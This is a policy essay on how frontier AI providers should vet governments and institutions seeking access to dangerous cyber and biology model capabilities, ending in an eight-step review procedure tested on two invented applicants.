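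Judge Karen Henderson gave a good answer in her Washington dissent by distinguishing sabotage from "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that a customer knows about. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can read them in advance and buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, a stated limit is a veto only if there is no other supplier, or if the government insists on having that one. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would leave Anthropic's replacement with the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and being called a security threat.

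However, alternatives could become scarcer. Allison-Hope and Levine cite a Financial Times report that the agency that buys for the US civilian government had drafted rules requiring AI suppliers to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". If every agency used that term, a provider could avoid it only by giving up all government work.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced within hours of the break with Anthropic, doesn't fit easily into either camp. It allows all lawful purposes, as Hegseth wanted, but it ties its exclusions to the laws in force at signing, so OpenAI too has limited what a future elected government can do with its models. OpenAI's own filters also give it more technical means of interfering than Lin found Anthropic had. The Pentagon would evidently accept a supplier's control if the supplier took its standards from existing law. Amodei told his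 staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he may have been biased against a rival that had just won the work.

A provider also cannot defer to democratic control where none exists. The "any lawful use" rule came from a cabinet secretary's memorandum, and a secretary's wishes are not law. The gap between officials' wishes and democratic control is wider in a country where the secret police ignore the courts, or where no election could remove their commanders. A provider that defers to elected governments must therefore find out which agencies answer to one. The fifth factor in Anthropic's policy on government exceptions already calls for much the same inquiry.

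### The provider's home state, as with arms

The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, acted on this view in June, when it used export controls to decide who could have Anthropic's strongest models. As Fried explains the reasoning, Washington has come to see frontier models as strategic goods, like advanced chips. A foreign laboratory with access can train a rival model on an American model's answers, a technique known as distillation, and an adversary can use a model's cyber abilities directly. On this view, choosing recipients is a matter of nonproliferation, which no state leaves to the manufacturer.

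A home state has advantages that no company can match. Its intelligence services may know that a water company is a front for a foreign army. It sees applications to every provider in the country, so an institution that one provider has refused can't quietly try the next. It also has to deal with the diplomatic consequences of a refusal, and courts and a legislature can at least ask it for reasons.

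In 2026 the American government gave few reasons for its decisions. De Mooy accepts that security review of powerful models is reasonable in principle, but she objects to a process that depends on discretion, because discretion favours applicants with the right relationships and politics. She calls the unpublished list of approved organisations "industrial policy without accountability" and expects that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will lack the standing to negotiate a place on it.

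She proposes a maximum review period for each model, after which the developer could release it unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. The government would choose from a fixed set of outcomes and publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed and what it decided. None of this would reveal how officials test a model. Without criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government chose bad recipients, and she does not show that it did.

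Allies have a different complaint. According to Fried, a French advisory council on AI called the June order "the materialization of the kill switch". A European hospital agency could lose a model overnight because of a decision in Washington, even though it had no vote in the American election and no part in the process. Arms-exporting states have always treated buyers this way, but a buyer can usually keep flying its aircraft for a while after the seller turns hostile.

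The comparison with arms exports fails when the customer is the home state itself. In the dispute over Claude, the American government was the recipient, so a rule that the home state decides would have let the Pentagon judge its own fitness. Export licensing doesn't address this problem because it covers only foreign recipients. The home state's claim to judge is strongest for those recipients, because it knows more about them than the provider does and has less reason to judge them too favourably, unless they are close allies.

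### A body outside both

Providers and governments both have interests in the outcome, which is the case for having someone else set the criteria and hear appeals. De Mooy's call for written reasons and a right of appeal would partly address this, though a government would still hear the appeal. Fried reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a related concession at the Vatican in May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical on AI. Olah argued that developers alone can't set the ethical boundaries of their systems, because competition and money shape what they build.

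The strongest argument against letting a provider judge is that its criteria involve political choices, and good intentions don't give a company's staff the authority to make those choices for other people. A provider that decides to favour institutions defending democracy must decide which states are democratic enough, and what to do when an elected ally starts to jail its opponents. In a country with two rival governments, it must choose which cyber agency to equip. A simpler rule, such as giving models first to "credible defenders", raises the same problem, because an American company may think first of firms that serve Americans, while a Kenyan citizen might think first of Kenya's own cyber agency.

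An outside body could publish the criteria, such as a requirement that a judge approve intrusive surveillance. Providers would apply them and give refused applicants written reasons. Applicants could then appeal to a panel cleared to see secret evidence. The panel would also need to hear from people who object to an approval, or it would correct only wrongful refusals. A journalist spied on by an approved agency has at least as strong a claim to a hearing as the agency does.

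The hard part is deciding what the panel could order. If it could force a provider to supply an agency, it would override the provider's duty under the UN principles. If it could only send the decision back, as the British court did with the Saudi arms licences, the provider might reach the same decision with better reasons. That would still be better than a refusal without reasons, which an applicant can't answer.

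Sceptics can fairly reply that no such body exists, and that its independence would depend on who appointed it. If the American government chose the members, foreign applicants would see little change. If many governments chose them, the states with the worst agencies would want seats, and a panel that needed their agreement might produce criteria that nobody could fail. The body would also have no power over a developer that publishes its weights from another country.

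An outside body would also have to decide quickly. The courts in effect played that role in Anthropic's case, but the first final ruling came exactly six months after Hegseth's order, and the rulings have not settled the matter. An agency that defends hospitals can't wait half a year for a decision about a model that its provider will have replaced by then. A standing panel with a deadline of a few weeks would avoid some of this delay, but it would examine each case less thoroughly.

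### Whose standards are in the scores?

Any of these judges would probably begin with the published governance indices, as NSO did. Freedom House is based in Washington, the Economist's democracy index is produced in London, and Transparency International is based in Berlin. Critics charge that such indices reflect the outlook of the countries that produce them. If the critics are right, a provider that relied on these indices would be applying a Western view of government while believing it was measuring objectively.

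Some evidence supports the charge. In 2001 the political scientists Steven Poe, Sabine Carey and Tanya Vazquez compared the State Department's human rights reports with Amnesty International's for 1976 to 1995, scoring both on the same scale. The two usually agreed, but where they differed, the State Department had at times been kinder to America's friends and trading partners and harsher on left-wing governments. In 2016 Nils Steiner compared Freedom House's ratings with those of other democracy indices. He found a clear bias towards American allies until the late 1980s, but only mixed evidence of bias since.

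Raters' standards may also drift. In 2024 Andrew Little and Anne Meng found that more objective signs of democracy, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little of the worldwide decline seen in experts' scores. The experts may have become more pessimistic, though researchers at V-Dem, a Sweden-based project that compiles one of the largest sets of such scores, tested for this and found little sign of it. Or the objective measures may be missing subtler damage, since a ruler can weaken the courts and still hold elections on time. The disagreement is unresolved, so a provider should hesitate before cutting off an agency because its country's score fell by a few points.

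Statistics can fix part of the problem, as V-Dem's method shows. V-Dem asks several experts about each country, including many from that country, and has experts rate some of the same invented cases. Suppose one expert gives a country's courts 2 out of 4 and another gives them 3. If the first also rates an invented court one point lower than the second, they probably agree about the country and differ only in strictness, and a statistical model can adjust for that. The model can't correct a prejudice that all the experts share about one country, because no rater would stand out.

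The known biases are small compared with the gaps between most countries. A five-point bias in the rough average used earlier to reconstruct NSO's scores would not have changed the outcome for Poland, which was far above the minimum for a sale, but would have decided it for Saudi Arabia, which was almost exactly at the minimum. Bias in an index therefore does the most harm when a provider uses the score as a cut-off, and much less when the score only determines how closely the provider examines a recipient.

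Even a perfectly fair country index would be unfair to some applicants, because it scores their country rather than them. Suppose 100 agencies in low-scoring countries apply and 30 of them would misuse the model. Excluding them all stops the 30 but turns away 70 that would have used it properly. If the provider instead assessed each agency, with a test that caught 80% of misusers and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, it would approve 56 of the proper users and 6 misusers. Excluding everybody would be better only if one case of misuse did more than about nine times as much harm as one proper use did good. That may well be true of a model that can write attacks on a power grid, but it is unlikely for one that summarises medical records. The test would make more mistakes of both kinds in a country where outsiders can't check what an agency tells them.

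The agencies that lose out are often those with the fewest alternatives. Poor countries tend to score worse for corruption and have less money to hire people who can find software flaws by hand. Some of the benefit reaches them anyway, because a flaw that an American bank finds in a common operating system gets repaired for everyone. But nobody else will search the code of a small country's tax office or hospital records system. If the provider looks only at the national score, the team that maintains this code can't get access by improving its audits, keeping better logs or letting outsiders inspect its work, because the score depends on things the team can't change, such as whether the country's courts are independent.

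## How should a model provider assess an institution?

If a country's score is unfair to a well-run agency, the provider has to assess the agency itself. Several published proposals offer part of a method for doing so.

### What the published proposals ask of a recipient

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a two-part review. The developer first decides which uses justify access to a dangerous ability and asks applicants to state their intended use. It then checks who they are and whether they seem trustworthy, using methods from banking such as government ID, lists of known terrorists and press searches. After granting access, it watches for changes such as a sudden jump in usage or a new account owner. These checks cover identity, purpose and conduct, so a ministry whose staff had valid ID and clean histories would pass even if no court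 could examine its work.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose putting regulators in charge of access instead of developers. They sort AI systems into three tiers and reserve the top one for "vetted organizations and purposes", with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. A system's tier depends on its capability, autonomy, field of use, declared purpose and safety record. These criteria all describe the system, but Toh and Jain say access should also reflect "organizational responsibility". They don't explain how a regulator would measure it.

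For cyber models, a strategy called differential access aims to give defenders better tools than attackers. It ranks organisations by how much depends on them and how safely they could use a powerful model. Applicants need sound security, no history of malicious behaviour and a way to monitor their own use. These criteria mostly assess internal governance. The top category includes the NSA alongside Apple and Microsoft, although the NSA also breaks into foreign networks.

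Proposals for biology focus more on oversight, probably because many laboratories already have safety committees. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that researchers apply through their university or company, which vouches for them and can lose its own access if it keeps vouching for people who misuse the model. The company hosting the model decides which institutions to trust. It might consider whether they have a biosafety committee, whether they do federally funded research under established oversight, how well they have followed rules before, and whether it already knows them. Considering federal funding and familiarity would favour well-connected American institutions. Hosts would also share a list of users and institutions they had cut off. One host's mistake could therefore spread to all of them, but the proposal leaves appeals to each host.

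*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, divides tools into four risk levels. Before handing over a full copy of the riskiest kind, a developer would verify the project, for example by checking that the institution supports or oversees it and by calling a colleague who knows the plans. Hosted access to the same tool would require only a confirmed identity, a link to the scientific community and a reason to use it. The institution's oversight therefore matters mainly when the developer can't monitor use itself. This makes sense if the developer catches misuse in time, but a hosted model can give a dangerous answer before anyone reads the log.

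Official guidance for surveillance exporters covers the customer's conduct. The US State Department's 2020 guidance is voluntary and has eight steps and a list of red flags, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. The EU's 2024 guidelines advise exporters to consider the recipient's record on human rights and international law, according to the accounting network RSM. But SIPRI notes that they mainly explain when an exporter should alert the licensing authority, which must make the hard decision. The American export-control office, BIS (2023), refers exporters with questions about an end user to the State Department's human rights reports, which cover whole countries.

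Arms makers have published little that would help a model provider assess an institution. RTX has an internal human rights council that helps assess risky sales, and General Dynamics says it may use site visits and searches for bad press, but few large arms makers explain their criteria. L3Harris's human rights policy has allowed it to drop a supplier for a breach but doesn't mention dropping a customer.

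None of the AI proposals sets a minimum level of outside oversight, so a reviewer who found that an agency had a weak inspector wouldn't know whether to refuse the agency access.

### A procedure in eight steps

A provider could combine the better parts of these proposals with lessons from the arms and spyware trades. Nobody has tested any of the steps below on AI customers, and some have more support than others.

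| Step | What supports it | What rests on judgement alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the ability and its worst plausible misuse | Whether a risk justifies refusal depends on the ratio of harm to benefit | The estimate of harm |
| 2. Identify the unit | A Polish agency allegedly misused Pegasus in a country with a good score | What to do if the applicant won't name the unit |
| 3. Gather evidence | Independent courts and past abuse help to predict abuse by states | The value of audits, punishment and security checks |
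| 4. Decide by a fixed rule | Germany kept to embargoes but often broke vaguer standards | Where to set the thresholds |
| 5. Attach conditions | NSO and Microsoft relied on outsiders to tell them about misuse | Which conditions are enough |
| 6. Set an expiry date and triggers for review | American vetters rejected no Egyptian candidates after the 2013 coup | How long approval should last |
| 7. Record reasons | British officials never decided whether Saudi air strikes had broken the law | How much to publish |
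| 8. Allow appeal | American officials suspended an Egyptian trainee, then found evidence that cleared his unit | Who should hear the appeal |

**Step 1** comes before anyone looks at the applicant. The reviewer writes down what the model would let the applicant do that public models don't, and the worst thing it could plausibly do with that ability. The request then goes into one of three classes:

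- ordinary, if the applicant could do about as much harm with a public model;
- serious, if misuse would harm particular people and cutting off access would stop most of it;
- grave, if misuse could kill many people or cripple essential services, or if most of the harm would continue after the provider cut off access.

An ordinary request needs only an identity check. If a request fits two classes, the reviewer should choose the higher one, as Toh and Jain do when they assign tiers.

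For **step 2**, the applicant names the office that will use the model, the people who will have accounts, and anyone who will receive the results. The reviewer also asks what else the office does, since a team that defends networks may also attack them. If a ministry won't say which office will use the model, the provider should base its assessment on the worst office that could use it.

**Step 3** covers four subjects. Wherever possible, the evidence should come from someone the applicant doesn't control.

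| Subject | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Who must approve each use or project, and an example of a request that person turned down |
| Outside oversight | Who can inspect the records without the unit's permission, and what they last found |
| Past abuse | Court rulings, complaints and press reports, and what happened to the people responsible |
| Security | Who can log in, who can copy the results, and when an outsider last checked |

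A provider should insist on an example of a request that the institution's overseers refused. A judge who has approved every request may be dealing with a very careful agency, or may not be reading the requests. A reviewer can learn little from overseers' titles alone. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models handle dangerous biology questions, lists differences in oversight among the obstacles to giving access only to verified scientists, along with shared passwords and the difficulty of checking intent.

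The reviewer grades each subject as sound, unproven or failed. "Sound" means someone independent has confirmed that the institution does well on that subject, and "failed" means the evidence suggests it does badly. Everything else is unproven, including a clean record in a country where nobody could safely report abuse. An institution with past abuse can still be graded sound on that subject if it punished the people responsible. The country's score only determines how closely the reviewer examines the institution.

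For **step 4**, the provider needs a rule it wrote before it saw the application. A reasonable one would approve a serious request if authorisation and outside oversight are both sound and nothing has failed. It would approve a grave request only if all four subjects are sound and someone outside the unit can see how the unit uses the model. The provider would never average the grades, so excellent security couldn't make up for an unpunished history of torture. Someone with no stake in the sale should apply the rule, and anyone who overrides it should have to sign a written explanation.

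The provider can test the rule on past cases. Hungary would have failed on authorisation because of the European court's ruling on its surveillance law. Italy might well have passed, given its courts and its parliamentary committee on intelligence. Even a good rule at step 4 will therefore clear some recipients that later face credible accusations, and the provider has to rely on later steps to deal with them.

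In **step 5**, the provider should favour conditions that work even if the recipient is dishonest, such as hosted access, named users, limits on the number of requests and a list of systems the team may test. Someone outside the unit must also be able to read the logs without asking it first. They should check single requests and look for patterns over weeks. Google DeepMind's paper describes how bank customers split up large transactions to avoid a $10,000 reporting threshold, and a recipient could similarly split an attack into harmless-looking questions.

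For biology, the provider could run a restricted model in a secured environment and check results before users take them out. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes this arrangement for data, using trusted research environments in which approved scientists bring their code to the secured data and can take out only results that have passed a risk check.

In **step 6**, approval might last a year for a serious request, as a Leahy clearance does, and six months for a grave one. The provider should review the approval earlier if there is a coup, a new surveillance law, the dismissal of an inspector, a credible report of misuse, a refusal to let anyone investigate such a report, or a new model that would move the request into a higher class. If the provider hasn't finished a review when the approval expires, access should stop. Otherwise a slow review would amount to approval,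 as it did for Israeli units.

**Steps 7 and 8** need only a page or two per case. The reviewer records the class, the grades, the evidence for each, and what would change the decision. The applicant gets a version without confidential sources. Someone who took no part in the decision, preferably from outside the company, hears the appeal. A 30-day limit would match the one the American government sets for approving validated end users. People who say an approved institution has harmed them should also be able to ask for a review.

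### An intelligence agency and a university laboratory

Halvern and Belmora are invented countries. On a rough average of published indices like the one used earlier to reconstruct NSO's scores, Halvern gets 84 out of 100 and Belmora 22.

Halvern's signals service asks for a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes working attacks. It says it will protect government networks, but the same office also breaks into foreign ones. A judge approves surveillance inside Halvern, while the service's own director approves operations abroad. Halvern's inspector of intelligence reads the service's policies but not its operational records. Six years ago a court found that the service had unlawfully monitored two journalists, and nobody was disciplined. An independent auditor rates the service's security as excellent. The service wants the model on its own classified network and forbids anyone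 else to log how the model is used.

The University of Belmora's virus laboratory asks for a restricted biology model to design vaccine candidates against a local fever. A safety board must approve each project. A regional health body appoints the board's members, most of whom live abroad, and the university can't dismiss them. Last year the board stopped a project, and its minutes record two minor safety breaches, which the laboratory reported and corrected. The laboratory accepts full logging by the provider and the board. Its weak point is security, because staff share computers and passwords.

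Both requests carry serious risks. A working attack on a power grid could spread long after the provider cut off the service, and a model that helps design vaccines might also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

| | Halvern's signals service | Belmora's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Failed, for operations abroad | Sound |
| Outside oversight | Unproven | Sound |
| Past abuse | Failed | Sound |
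| Security | Sound | Failed at first, sound after repairs |
| Can an outsider see the use? | No | Yes |
| Result under NSO's thresholds | Top band, probably a light check | Refused, below the minimum of 25 |
| Result under the procedure | Refused as submitted | Approved for one project, for six months |

The provider tells the laboratory that its security is the only obstacle to approval. The laboratory gives each of its 12 users a separate login and a security key, an outside auditor confirms the change, and the provider approves the vaccine project. The model runs in a trusted research environment, and requests to make the virus spread more easily stay blocked. Belmora's interior ministry could still order the laboratory to hand over its accounts and tell no one. If it did, the board members abroad could see the new activity in the logs and warn the provider.

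The provider also gives the signals service its reasons and two alternatives. First, Halvern could set up a separate defensive office with hosted access, which the provider would assess as a new applicant. The office's logs would go to the inspector, who would need legal power to read them and to suspend the office's use of the model. Second, the provider could keep the model, test the government's networks itself and hand over a list of the flaws it finds. It would also have to tell the software's makers about the flaws, since the service could otherwise use them against other countries.

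Country scores may be right to rate an agency in Halvern as less likely to misuse a model than a laboratory in Belmora, but the expected length of misuse also depends on how soon someone would discover it. Suppose the chance of misuse over a year is 5% for the agency and 10% for the laboratory. If nobody can see what the agency does, its misuse could continue for all 12 months, while the logs might expose the laboratory's misuse after one. The expected length of misuse would then be 0.6 months for the agency (5% of 12) and 0.1 months for the laboratory (10% of 1). In biology, however, one month could be enough for a disaster, so the provider checks the laboratory's results before they leave.

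These applications were built to separate the two methods, so they show what each method responds to but not which one predicts misuse better. Under the procedure, a provider would refuse the laboratory if the university's rector could appoint and dismiss the safety board. If Halvern created the defensive office, the provider might approve it. Neither change would noticeably affect either country's score.

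### Four objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for a large company. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 applications a year, 150 of them are serious or grave, and a full review of each of those costs $20,000. The reviews would cost $3 million a year, or less than 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Smaller developers would find the cost harder to meet. Carter and Butchello's interviewees mentioned hosting bills, legal fees and the staff needed to keep checking users. Smaller developers could share a platform that does the reviews for all of them. Poor applicants may also need help, because an outside security audit could use up a laboratory's equipment budget.

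Delay does more damage, since a hospital network may be under attack while the reviewer waits for a judge to call back. A provider can reduce the delay by approving an institution for a class of capabilities instead of a single model, so that most new releases need no new review. It can also give an applicant narrower access within days, such as a tool that scans only the applicant's own code. In an emergency, it could grant full access for two weeks and let it lapse unless the reviewer finishes by then. Some good applicants will still wait too long.

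Applicants will also learn what reviewers want and produce it. A policy document is easy to write, but a court ruling against the applicant's own agency, or a decision by a board abroad to stop a project, is harder to fake. Reviewers should give such evidence the most weight and recheck a random sample of approved institutions. These measures won't stop a government that is willing to set up a convincing front organisation. Feldman and colleagues concede that their own scheme is also not a complete defence against well-resourced states.

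Intelligence services raise the hardest objection, that they can't show a foreign company their targets or methods. Italy made this argument against Paragon, and it is a fair one. But the provider doesn't need to see these secrets if an inspector with the right clearance can read the logs and answer a few fixed questions, such as whether a judge approved each operation and whether anyone outside the named office used the model. Before relying on the inspector, the provider should find out who appoints the inspector and whether the agency has ever had to change course because of a finding. Without such an inspector, an agency may be unable to give outsiders grounds for trust, even if it has good reasons for secrecy. The provider can then refuse a high-stakes request without accusing the agency of wrongdoing.
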